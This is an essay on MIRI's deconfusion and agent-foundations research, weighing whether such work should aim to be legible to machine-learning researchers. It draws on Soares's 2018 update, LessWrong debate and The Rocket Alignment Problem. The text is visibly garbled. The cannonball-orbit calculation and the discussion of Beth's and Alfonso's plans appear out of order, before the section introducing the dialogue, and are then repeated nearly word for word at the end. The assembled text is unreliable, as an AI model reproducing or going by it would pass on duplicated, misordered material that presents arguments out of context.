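# Deconfusion research and whether it should aim to be legible to machine learning

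## What deconfusion research is and what it means to be legible

Deconfusion research is work on the concepts that people use to think about a subject. In AI safety, the term is mainly associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Much of MIRI's research has been mathematics about idealised reasoners. This work has little in common with ordinary machine learning, the field that produces today's AI systems by training them on data. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private, and encouraged its researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience. Critics object that outsiders cannot catch mistakes in research they cannot assess.

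The underlying problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein reserved the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and held that good behaviour in tests would not be enough to establish this. They gave the example of an evolutionary search program meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that designers also need a formal understanding of why a system should behave well outside the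 test.

In a 2018 MIRI strategy update, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, defined deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, Soares recalled wondering at age ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, when subtracting infinity from both sides seemed to give 8 = 0. Soares thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused about infinity.

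Georg Cantor's work in the late nineteenth century cleared this up. He defined two collections as having the same size if their members can be paired off with nothing left over. If we add eight new objects to the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number *n* with *n* + 8. Nothing is left over, so the enlarged collection is the same size as the original. The trouble lay in subtraction. Removing the even numbers from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, while removing every number above 8 leaves eight. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single answer, so the step that led to 8 = 0 is not allowed. Soares could think clearly about this at twenty, though he was nowhere near Cantor's equal, because deconfusion passes from one person to another.

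Soares suspected that people were still as confused about "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a goal as they had been about infinity before Cantor. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the human champions at chess and Go, seem harmless partly because they reason only about a board and not about the real world. Yet a hunter-gatherer who thinks the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world, however mistakenly, while a chess program with a perfect picture of the board is not. Soares could not state the difference precisely, and took that as a sign of a confusion that also made it hard to name the alignment problem. This evidence is partly introspective, and a sceptic can fairly answer that engineers often build good things using vague terms.

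### Agent foundations

MIRI's best-known deconfusion work is called agent foundations. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some writers call most of the programme "highly reliable agent design", although the 2014 agenda also covered how to specify good goals and how to build systems that tolerate their designers' errors.

Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain the ambition. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out every possible continuation as a branching tree and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical shortcut should approximate. Poe had no such idea. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general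 intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

Much of the research falls under three questions:

- **Reasoning about oneself:** how can a reasoner think accurately about a world that contains it, including its own workings and any smarter successor it might build?
- **Decision theory:** what makes one available action better than another, when the agent will in fact take only one of them?
- **Uncertainty about mathematics:** how confident should a reasoner be in a mathematical statement that it has not yet proved or refuted (the question that MIRI's 2016 method, logical induction, addresses)?

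A puzzle in Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this kind of research. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code, so it can work out what it will do. Suppose it becomes certain that it will take the five. The usual way to value taking the ten is to calculate the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. That calculation divides by the probability of taking the ten, which is now zero, so the result is undefined.

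An agent that searches for logical proofs about its options can choose the worse one. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent that chooses between $5 and $10 and, given enough time to search, always takes the $5. It finds a valid proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a false premise implies anything. Making the agent somewhat uncertain about its own behaviour often doesn't fix this. The $10 is clearly the right choice, but researchers lack a definition of "what would happen if" that gives this answer for an agent that can predict itself.

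### What machine-learning researchers expect of a paper

Machine learning has a more public measure of progress. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reduces the method to a few steps: researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything they like with the first, rank their models on the second, and compete. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early benchmark, models identify the digit in a small grey image of handwriting, and the score is the share of unseen images they get right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved and have moved on. Freiesleben and Zezulka use Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the resulting norm that a new method is justified largely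 by beating the best earlier one.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) supports this with a line-by-line analysis of the main sections of 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half of them about a decade older than the rest. It recorded every quality that the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of them, generalization (success on new cases) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. The sample was not random, and its newest papers date from 2019. But authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers, so the figures are a fair guide to what authors think reviewers want.

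In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. In practice, an author must support each claim with analysis or experiment, give enough detail for an expert to reproduce the result, say how the work differs from what came before, and persuade the reviewer that others will use or learn from it. Reviewers also consider whether the work is complete or still in progress, which is awkward for early-stage research.

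However, the same guidelines have a separate category for theory papers, where correct proofs matter most and reviewers should not mark a paper down for lacking experiments. A new mathematical definition can also count as a contribution if it helps people study something interesting. The common complaint that machine learning accepts only benchmark scores is therefore too strong, at least as a description of the 2026 rules.

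### Fields without a paradigm

Standards like these require a good deal of agreement. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called such agreement a paradigm. It includes shared theory, methods, model solutions and ideas about what counts as a contribution. Scientists within a paradigm do "normal science". They solve puzzles that their colleagues recognise as puzzles, and everyone can tell when one of them has succeeded. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such agreement, so rival schools each start again from the foundations and gather facts without a common view of which facts matter.

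Machine learning has a paradigm in roughly this sense, and benchmarks are central to it. People who describe alignment as pre-paradigmatic mean that its researchers do not yet agree on what the problems are, let alone on what would solve them. If they are right, alignment has no settled test of success, and a test borrowed from a neighbouring field may measure the wrong thing. But being pre-paradigmatic is no reason to credit a field before it has results, since alchemy also had rival schools.

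### Three ways to be legible

"Legible to machine learning" can mean that a machine-learning researcher is able to *follow* a piece of work, *check* it for errors, or *see its value* by the standards of the field. Work often allows one of these without another. Anyone can follow a plainly written essay on the dangers of AI, but there may be no procedure for checking it. A computer can verify a proof that is too long for any human to follow. When a company reports a record score for a model it will not release, outside researchers can see the value of the result but can't check it.

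The important case for deconfusion research is work that outsiders can follow and check but see no reason to want. A hypothetical example is a two-page paper about a program that must forecast its own behaviour. The program prints a number *p*, its probability that it will press a certain button in the next minute. It then follows a fixed rule, pressing the button if *p* is less than ½ and leaving it alone otherwise. The theorem is that the forecast will be wrong by at least ½, however the program arrives at *p*.

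The proof has two cases. If *p* is below ½, the program certainly presses the button, so the right forecast was 1 and the error is more than ½. If *p* is ½ or above, the program certainly does not press it, so the right forecast was 0 and the error is *p*, which is at least ½.

A reader who knows school algebra can follow this and confirm that the two cases cover everything. A machine-learning reviewer might still reject it within minutes, because it contains no method, improves no score and answers no question that anyone in the field was asking. The theorem matters to the imaginary authors because they had been assuming that a good reasoner can always forecast its own actions accurately, and they now know they must give up or qualify that assumption. Someone who never relied on the assumption might find the theorem interesting but would have nothing to revise.

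Soares complained of something close to this in the 2018 update. Soares thought AI had no venue for announcing that one used to be confused about a question and was now slightly less so, and the new insight tends to sound obvious once stated. Soares also conceded that the papers written for academic publication had explained the original confusion poorly. That is a failure of the first kind, since readers could not follow what the theorems were for, and better writing would partly fix it. Better writing may not help with a reader who understands the purpose but does not share it. A reviewer's indifference also doesn't show who is right. The two-page theorem might be the start of a useful theory of self-prediction, or it might be trivial, and the reviewer right to reject it.

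### MIRI's research from 2013 to 2018

MIRI later kept its distance from outside audiences, but it originally chose to work on mathematics partly to make its research legible to mathematicians. Under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, it had divided its efforts among research, training in rationality and an annual conference. By April 2013 it had dropped the training and the conference, and it turned to mathematics. MIRI (2013) gave academic "traction" as one reason. It argued that strategic writing about AI risk rested on assumptions many researchers rejected, whereas a mathematician with the right background could quickly grasp a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it, whether or not it seemed important for society. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one draft result within hours of its appearance online. In *2013 in Review*, MIRI estimated that it had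 produced about as much public research that year on "Friendly AI", its older term for aligned AI, as in all previous years combined.

MIRI released Soares and Fallenstein's agenda on 23 December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. According to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute began calling it "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting to pursue in parallel.

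The second agenda dealt with machine learning directly. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) committed half of its research team to it for at least a year, and said the work was better suited to collaboration with AI researchers than recent results on logical uncertainty were. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight problems that July. One was to build a classifier that detects when its training data leave the answer open. If every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, the system should request clarification when shown a Soviet tank on a cloudy day instead of guessing from the brightness.

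MIRI's *New paper* (2016) placed this agenda between two others. Agent foundations began with the problems researchers understood least, while "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, began with those easiest to connect to existing research.

The balance soon shifted. In April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced a set of exploratory projects that the institute would keep from the public at least until late that year. Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the four people who wrote the machine-learning agenda, had left by the middle of 2017, as a MIRI newsletter reported. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), progress on that agenda with a machine-learning flavour was to go under "other" rather than under its own heading.

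Soares's update, later in 2018, described new work that used software, much of it written in the programming language Haskell, to test the researchers' intuitions. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, that people could understand and direct more easily. The update also announced a policy MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. The main reasons were speed and concern that publishing could help others build dangerous systems. Five years earlier, MIRI had listed being read by outsiders as an advantage of mathematical work.

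## The case against aiming for legibility

In its 2018 update, MIRI combined its policy of secrecy with advice that researchers treat explaining their work as a secondary priority. Only the advice concerns legibility, which is separate from secrecy. A group can publish everything without trying to suit its readers, and a company can keep secret a training method that any machine-learning researcher would admire.

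The update describes Soares's reasons for both the policy and the advice, and Soares said it was not meant as an argument that would bring every rational person to the same strategy. MIRI also expected its ideas to reach AI developers eventually. It thought most of its impact would come from futures in which its research led to an understanding of alignment that AI researchers could learn, much as people now learn calculus. The claim is therefore about what should guide early research, before there is anything to teach.

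### Why secrecy is a separate question

MIRI kept research private partly because alignment research might help people build more powerful AI. It could not tell in advance which of its ideas would help them, and Soares used two comparisons to explain why.

MIRI's ideas might turn out to be harmless, like interval arithmetic, which returns a lower and an upper bound where ordinary computer arithmetic returns a single rounded answer. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. Interval arithmetic keeps track of errors but makes no calculation faster, and MIRI would want to spread ideas like it as widely as possible. The worry is that MIRI's ideas might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. An idea of that kind might take five or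 ten years to show its effects.

Soares added that the worry was already slowing the research. People at MIRI shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

These are reasons to keep results private, but they don't show that machine-learning researchers are bad judges of which results are good. If anything, they suggest the opposite, because an idea is dangerous in this sense only if those researchers would eventually find it useful.

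MIRI expected its policy of secrecy to make it harder to find and assess new researchers, and to give donors less to go on. It would also get less feedback from outside and do less to speed up other people's work, and keeping secrets would bring social and practical burdens. Soares planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, was not very worried about doing less to help outsiders, and thought MIRI would probably face the other problems in full.

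Readers on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, discussed these costs in the comments on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post linking to the update. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building a field but sensible for a group that cared only about research progress. TurnTrout, a commenter who was planning a dissertation on related questions, expected it to be frustrating to rediscover things MIRI already knew.

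### Clearer concepts need not improve a working system

The central argument against aiming for legibility is that deconfusion research produces understanding rather than tools for machine-learning researchers. MIRI did not expect those researchers to use logical induction. A few years before the 2016 paper on it, MIRI's researchers could not write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, even in principle. Soares was excited that they now could, rather than by any particular theorem or algorithm in the paper. MIRI also wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency with its newer software, which Soares said would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

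Soares argued that clearer concepts are worth having even if they improve nothing engineers can measure, because people can build a powerful AI without them. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of what intelligence is. It favoured whatever spread genes, but people ended up pursuing things that only correlated with spreading genes in the past, so they now eat ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent might similarly produce a system that does well in training while pursuing something its designers never intended. If so, benchmark scores can keep rising while nobody understands how to aim the system, and a researcher who judges each idea by its effect on the scores may discard the ideas that matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a similar point in a dialogue about engineers who try to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian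 mechanics.

Mathematicians have made a related complaint about AI. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, who accept that AI can solve major open problems but hold that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

The argument works only if researchers can tell a clearer concept from one that merely feels clearer. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations. *Agent foundations* (Alex Altair, 2025) went further and defended doing without experiments. Altair, who works in the field, thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only an understanding of it. Altair compares this work to the theory of computation, where Alan Turing wanted to understand computing machines in general,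 and doubts that Turing got past any difficulty in the 1936 paper by running an experiment.

An anonymous commenter replying to Altair argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a vast number of similar-looking models fail to, and that proving theorems within a model can't show which kind it is. The commenter suggested that researchers could at least test their theories on humans and current AI systems, since both behave like agents in some respects. The commenter also doubted that computation was a fair comparison, because it turned out to have an unusually neat theory and many other intuitive ideas have not. The commenter quoted a similar argument from Richard Ngo, who said that looking for simple laws worked well in physics for the planets but would be a poor way to find out what makes people happy or start-ups succeed.

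Another reader, aysja, answered that many basic concepts, including Turing's, did begin with abstract thinking. The commenter replied that these concepts became established only after scientists had checked them against the world. This seems to be the most serious gap in MIRI's case. A benchmark may well measure the wrong thing, but that isn't evidence that there is a compact theory of intelligence to find.

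### Translating an idea too early can spoil it

An author who wants an established field to understand an early idea has to put it in the field's existing terms. Those terms divide the subject in a certain way. If the new idea is that the divisions are in the wrong places, restating it in those terms brings the old divisions back. MIRI suggested that this may be why early scientific work has so often come from people who were solitary or far from their colleagues.

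In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned anonymous reviews of several MIRI papers. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, which included predictions made beforehand. One of the papers grew out of a question about a reasoner that watches computer programs finish, one after another, and learns to predict what later ones will output. The paper presented this as a problem in online learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes a series of predictions and learns from the outcomes. Some programs run for an extremely long time, so the outcomes could arrive after unlimited delays.

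Soares predicted that reviewers would sense that the authors were forcing a problem into a place where it did not fit, and he agreed that the authors were doing this. Reviewers would also ask why the paper ignored the field's obvious simplifications. An author could have adopted them to please reviewers and produced a better paper, but most of them would have broken its connection with the question MIRI cared about.

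But this argument shows harm only where the field's terms misdescribe the subject. If the terms are just unfamiliar to the newcomer, translation takes some time and may improve the idea. In a comment on Bensinger's post, John Maxwell gave the example of optimization, one of MIRI's central concepts. In machine learning, "optimization" nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI used the word for that, but also for what an agent does when it changes its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both. If he was right, trying to speak the field's language would have removed a confusion.

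The appeal to solitary scientists is weaker than the online-learning example. Pace supported it with a passage from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948 and said those years gave him the ability to ignore consensus. Grothendieck recalled contemporaries more brilliant than he was who did beautiful work but never questioned the framework they inherited. Neither Soares nor Pace counted the people who worked alone for years on a private framework that came to nothing, and there must have been many.

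### An imagined audience takes up attention

Soares also thought that researchers spend more effort than they realise on how their work will look to other people. He thought they discover how much only when they go into a closed room for a long time and promise themselves that the conversation will stay there. Start-up founders had told similar stories about developing a product in secret. MIRI did not consider this a major reason on its own.

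The argument depends on most of this effort being wasted. Some of it surely is, such as time spent guessing which fashionable phrase a reviewer will like. But people also find flaws in their own reasoning by imagining a hostile reader, and a researcher who stops doing so may feel freer partly because nobody is objecting. The reports from MIRI's closed rooms can't settle the matter, because working there removed two worries at once, about looking foolish and about releasing something dangerous, and because the people reporting worked at the institute that was adopting the policy.

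### Resolved confusions sound obvious

Soares complained that resolved confusions sound obvious and so have no venue in AI. Yudkowsky had already made the point more strongly in an email that Soares reproduced, written before the 2016 reviews. He expected the techniques people could actually use in a safe AI to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took a difficult and impressive proof as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around".

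Researchers with no stake in MIRI had noticed the same effect. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and nine other theoretical computer scientists warned in *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory* that conference committees in their field gave too much weight to technical difficulty and treated simplicity as a fault. They argued that a conceptual advance comes to seem obvious because experts have absorbed it completely. They proposed asking anyone who dismisses a paper as obvious, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?" The signatories included Shafi Goldwasser and Richard Karp, two of the most eminent people in the field.

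A year later, Oded Goldreich wrote in *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?* (2009) that the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science preferred papers of average difficulty to easier ones with a much more important conceptual message. Goldreich was also helping to start a conference that would give more weight to concepts. That conference, now called ITCS, is inviting papers "introducing a new concept, model or understanding" for its January 2027 meeting, including bold proposals at a preliminary stage. Soares's complaint was about AI and ITCS covers theoretical computer science, but much of MIRI's work was closer to that field. So the bias is real, but one research community recognised it and started a conference to counter it.

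A new conference doesn't solve the harder problem of telling insights from truisms, since both can sound obvious. In the discussion on Aaronson's blog, an anonymous reader observed that reviewers can usually agree that a difficult proof contains something non-trivial, but may not agree on which concepts are important, and could all be wrong. The mathematician Gil Kalai opposed the statement, saying referees already knew that a short proof may or may not be ingenious, so they had to judge one paper at a time. Technical difficulty is a poor measure of worth, but reviewers can at least recognise it. Anyone who asks them to ignore it should give them another way to tell an insight from a platitude, and MIRI did not offer one.

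### Other researchers already cover the legible problems

In its 2018 update, MIRI reasoned that most research motivated by the dangers of advanced AI was by then an attempt at outreach, influence or field-building. Many researchers chose their technical problems partly to draw others in. MIRI thought it had no special talent for outreach and would contribute more by working directly on the core problems.

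A more general version appears in Soares's 2016 comments. One reviewer had given double Q-learning as an example of the research that good safety work should resemble. Q-learning, a popular method for learning by trial and error, estimates how much reward each action will bring and takes the highest estimate as the value of the best action. That estimate is often high partly by luck, so the method is systematically overoptimistic. Double Q-learning, a later version, keeps two sets of estimates, picks an action with one and values it with the other. This reduces the bias and improved the performance of modern systems.

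Soares agreed this research was worthwhile, but thought the machine-learning community was well placed to do it without MIRI's help. An extra researcher would therefore make more difference on questions that did not suit established methods, and some of those questions might not be very hard. In Soares's opinion, MIRI's best results had come from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". One of these results concerned the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. MIRI researchers used Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability, to show that two different programs can cooperate in a single round without leaving themselves open to exploitation.

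People may neglect a problem because it is unfashionable, but also because it is unimportant or hopeless. Soares saw that the underlying disagreement with the reviewer was about whether a small research effort could change how people build AI as much as deep learning did when it replaced the handwritten rules of expert systems, and whether safety required such a change. Someone who answers no to either question has little reason to care that a problem is neglected.

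Even if Soares was right on both counts, the argument is about which problems researchers should choose, not how they should present the results. A group could pick a question that machine learning ignores and still work hard to explain it to machine-learning researchers. The argument is strong against letting conference reviewers set the agenda, but it doesn't justify writing papers they can't follow.

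### Distillation can come later

Finally, MIRI thought it could safely postpone distillation, which means turning rough early ideas into a short, clear form that others can use. Michael Faraday filled his notebooks with observations about electricity and magnetism, and most scientists lost little by waiting for James Clerk Maxwell's equations.

Soares's more recent example was the idea of AI risk. In 1998, even serious thinkers said things about it that now sound confused, for instance that the economy was already superintelligent, or that people could always unplug a dangerous machine. By 2018, a fourteen-year-old could avoid these confusions by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Machine-learning scientists began to take the subject seriously only after its proponents had cleared up their own thinking, and Soares thought the scientists had been right to distrust the earlier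 arguments. On this view, promoting half-formed ideas wastes effort and may put off people who would accept the finished version.

Soares also believed that deconfusion is largely serial, meaning that researchers cannot reach some insights until earlier ones have matured. Recruiting a hundred more people would therefore speed it up less than one might hope. Soares returned to this in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), which contrasts such work with observing how current AI systems behave. Many people can make observations at the same time, but conceptual work might, in the worst case, have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory.

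That last remark counts against postponing distillation, because a new generation cannot grow up with a theory that nobody has shown them. Donald Hobson, another commenter under Bensinger's post, pointed out that many of the people who would make the important breakthroughs were probably not researchers yet. They would be reading MIRI's work to learn the subject and to find out whether they had the ability for it, and Hobson thought even rough scraps would help them. Serial progress also makes early mistakes more damaging, because all later work depends on them, which is a reason to seek outside checking sooner. The example of *Superintelligence* fits the argument imperfectly, since Bostrom and others had argued about its ideas in public for years before the book appeared.

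MIRI's plan also required that distillation come in time. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, an essay on choosing alignment research, describes how research can fail by being too concrete for its findings to carry over to far more capable systems, or too abstract to connect with practice before those systems arrive. The risk of being too late was especially awkward for MIRI, because it gave haste as a reason for postponing exposition, and a shorter timeline would also leave less time to explain the results to the people who had to use them.

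### A later and stronger version

Later defenders of illegible research have sometimes claimed more than MIRI did. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who did research at MIRI and had worked on alignment for about a decade, wrote in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025) that the most important problems "tend to be illegible". Benson-Tilsen's reasoning is that minds are large and complicated, and that many of their features are foreign to any current method of studying them. Researchers who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" are therefore searching where it is easy to see instead of where the answer lies. In 2018 MIRI had hoped to clear up confusions with mathematics and software experiments. Benson-Tilsen thinks these are not enough, and most of MIRI's own published research was mathematical.

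Benson-Tilsen warned that people who choose illegible problems should expect less funding, less mentoring and fewer collaborators, though they can offset this by doing some legible work on the side. Benson-Tilsen also advised them to notice when they are hoping an idea is good because it would win them recognition. This is a better argument than Soares's point about attention, because wanting approval can distort a researcher's judgement as well as take up time. But approval from a small circle that admires illegible work can distort judgement too. To guard against that, Benson-Tilsen recommended that newcomers repeatedly invent complete proposals for a safe AI and then work out why each one must fail.

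The post offered no evidence for its main claim, and Benson-Tilsen said at the start that it was quickly written advice without caveats or justification. A reader also noted in the comments that the ability to contribute to this kind of research is itself illegible, perhaps even to the person who has it. Benson-Tilsen agreed and had no good solution. The obvious test was to pay newcomers to investigate from scratch for one to four years, which would demand a lot from everyone involved.

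In the same discussion, Benson-Tilsen conceded a lot to the other side, saying that although most current research on AI systems hardly counted as alignment research, some of it made the risks of AI clearer to other people. At the margin, really good work of that kind was arguably much more important than actual alignment research, because it could help slow the development of more powerful AI. Slowing development was more likely to succeed than alignment research, and more likely to help soon.

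It has also travelled a distance *vt*, and over that distance the ground has dropped by about *v*²*t*²/2*R*, where *R* is the radius of the Earth. The ball stays at the same height if the two drops are equal, which happens when *v*² = *gR*. So:

*v* = √(*gR*) = √(9.81 × 6,371,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

At this speed the ball travels 7.9 kilometres in the first second and falls 4.9 metres, while the ground curves away by the same amount. The ball is then as high as before and still moving parallel to the ground, so the same thing happens every second. One trip around the Earth, about 40,000 kilometres, takes 84 minutes. At 5 kilometres per second, the ground would curve away by only 2 metres while the ball fell 4.9, and the ball would soon land.

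The calculation shows that a craft in orbit is falling the whole time, and that it stays up because of its sideways speed rather than its height. The same reasoning explains why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, a basic question that Beth says her world can't answer. The Earth is falling towards the Sun, but it also moves sideways at about 30 kilometres per second.

A faster cannonball, fired horizontally at about 11.1 kilometres per second, follows a long ellipse that reaches the Moon's distance five days later, on the opposite side of the Earth. (This ignores the Moon's own gravity.) The Moon moves about 66 degrees around its orbit in that time, so to hit it, the gunner must fire when the Moon is about 25 degrees below the horizon. For this route, Beth is right to suspect that the correct course may not involve pointing at the Moon at all.

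However, Alfonso's second plan is better than Beth allows. On an airless Earth that didn't spin, a ball fired straight up at 11.1 kilometres per second would also reach the Moon, provided the gunner aimed at where the Moon would be when the ball arrived. Alfonso doesn't know how far ahead to aim. That depends on how long the journey takes, which depends on how gravity weakens with distance. He could work it out from the theory he thinks he can do without, or find it by trial and error.

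One reader observed that a craft already in orbit can reach the Moon by heading towards it as it comes over the horizon. This is roughly true, since the best moment to do so is a few minutes before moonrise. But the method requires the craft to be in orbit already, and orbit is what Beth is trying to understand.

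## The rocket alignment story and what it shows

*The Rocket Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky's dialogue about reaching the Moon, tries to explain in detail what MIRI's mathematics was for. MIRI published it in 2018, the same year as its strategy update. It is set in a world where people have aircraft and have aimed cannons since the sixteenth century, but nobody has invented calculus or discovered Newton's laws. Beth works for the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which has the same initials as the real MIRI. Alfonso is a sceptic who expects "spaceplanes" to develop from ordinary aircraft and thinks the Sun circles the Earth.

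### Beth, Alfonso and the cannonball

Alfonso has read news stories about spaceplanes attacking cities or falling under the control of celestial spirits, and he assumes Beth's institute worries about these. Beth instead worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there. It makes little difference who launches it, because nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky. Alfonso thinks the pilot can point the craft at the Moon, climb, and correct the course on the way, aiming ahead of the Moon if its movement is a problem. Beth can't prove these plans fail, but she is fairly sure they do, and she suspects steering fins stop working at great heights.

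Her institute works on a question that seems unrelated to this. If the Earth were perfectly round and had no air, at what angle and speed would an ideal cannon have to fire a ball for it to keep circling the Earth without hitting the ground? Beth calls this the "tiling positions" problem. Alfonso points out that engineers gave up on space cannons long ago, and that pilots do not aim at the ground.

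Beth has written several series of articles explaining why cannons won't work for getting to the Moon, but she studies cannonballs because the mathematics of aiming them already exists. When a rocket's changing thrust and air friction are included, her colleagues can't even prove that it won't fly round the Earth in a square. She reasons that anyone able to plot a course to a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, and since nobody can solve that problem, nobody is close to plotting the course.

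Alfonso also asks why the institute pays people to add up many tiny vectors (arrows that each stand for a small movement). Beth explains that her colleagues often need to work out a changing position from a changing acceleration and don't know how. They call this problem "logical undiscreteness". Alfonso can't imagine a pilot getting into trouble for lack of smaller vectors. He expects safety researchers to work closely with aircraft engineers and show that their designs are useful. Beth answers that he is assuming too direct a connection between today's mathematics and future rockets.

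Most of the parts have a counterpart in AI:

| In the story | In AI |
|---|---|
| Spaceplanes that grow out of aircraft | Powerful AI that grows out of current machine learning |
| Celestial spirits in the newspapers | Press stories about machines turning evil |
| Fins that engineers can test | Safety research with measurable results on current systems |
| "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel", by cannon | "Good old-fashioned AI", which relied on handwritten rules |
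| Tiling positions | Tiling agents |
| Logical undiscreteness | Logical uncertainty |

In MIRI's research, a tiling agent is one that can build a successor and trust it to pursue the same goals, even when that successor builds its own. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Before it builds another agent of the same kind, it must prove that whatever the new agent proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of axioms contains a general proof that everything provable in it is true. In the simplest designs, each agent can therefore trust only a successor with weaker axioms than its own, so the axioms get weaker with each generation.

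This match is partly a pun, as one reader on LessWrong concluded. A cannonball that returns to its starting point at its starting speed will do so again, and a chain of trustworthy successors has the same repeating structure. But an AI that builds other AIs needs its goals to carry over to them, while a rocket to the Moon doesn't need to repeat its path. The match with logical uncertainty (uncertainty about unproved mathematics) is closer, because MIRI's researchers kept running into that problem while working on something else, as Beth's colleagues do with the missing calculus.

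### Solving the problem that Beth cannot

The solution needs only school mathematics today, and it shows how Beth's two projects fit together.

A falling object near the ground speeds up by about 9.8 metres per second every second. To find how far it falls in the first second, we can divide the second into ten parts, pretend that the speed stays constant during each part, and add up the ten small movements. This gives 4.41 metres with ten parts, 4.85 with a hundred, and 4.895 with a thousand. The sums approach 4.9 metres, and calculus gives that limit directly. Beth's colleagues are trying to work out this kind of calculation when they add up ever tinier vectors.

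Now suppose the cannon fires a ball horizontally, just above the ground, at speed *v*. The ball falls, but the ground also curves away beneath it. After a short time *t* the ball has fallen ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It has also travelled a distance *vt*, and over that distance the ground has dropped by about *v*²*t*²/2*R*, where *R* is the radius of the Earth. The ball stays at the same height if the two drops are equal, which happens when *v*² = *gR*. So:

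*v* = √(*gR*) = √(9.81 × 6,371,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

At this speed the ball covers 7.9 kilometres in the first second and falls 4.9 metres, while the ground curves away by the same 4.9 metres. The ball is then still at its original height and moving parallel to the ground, so the same thing happens every second. It circles the Earth, a distance of about 40,000 kilometres, in 84 minutes. At 5 kilometres per second, the ground would drop by only 2 metres in the first second while the ball fell 4.9, so the ball would soon land.

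The calculation shows that a craft in orbit is falling the whole time, and that it stays up because of its sideways speed rather than its height. The same reasoning explains why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, a basic question that Beth says her world can't answer. The Earth is falling towards the Sun, but it also moves sideways at about 30 kilometres per second.

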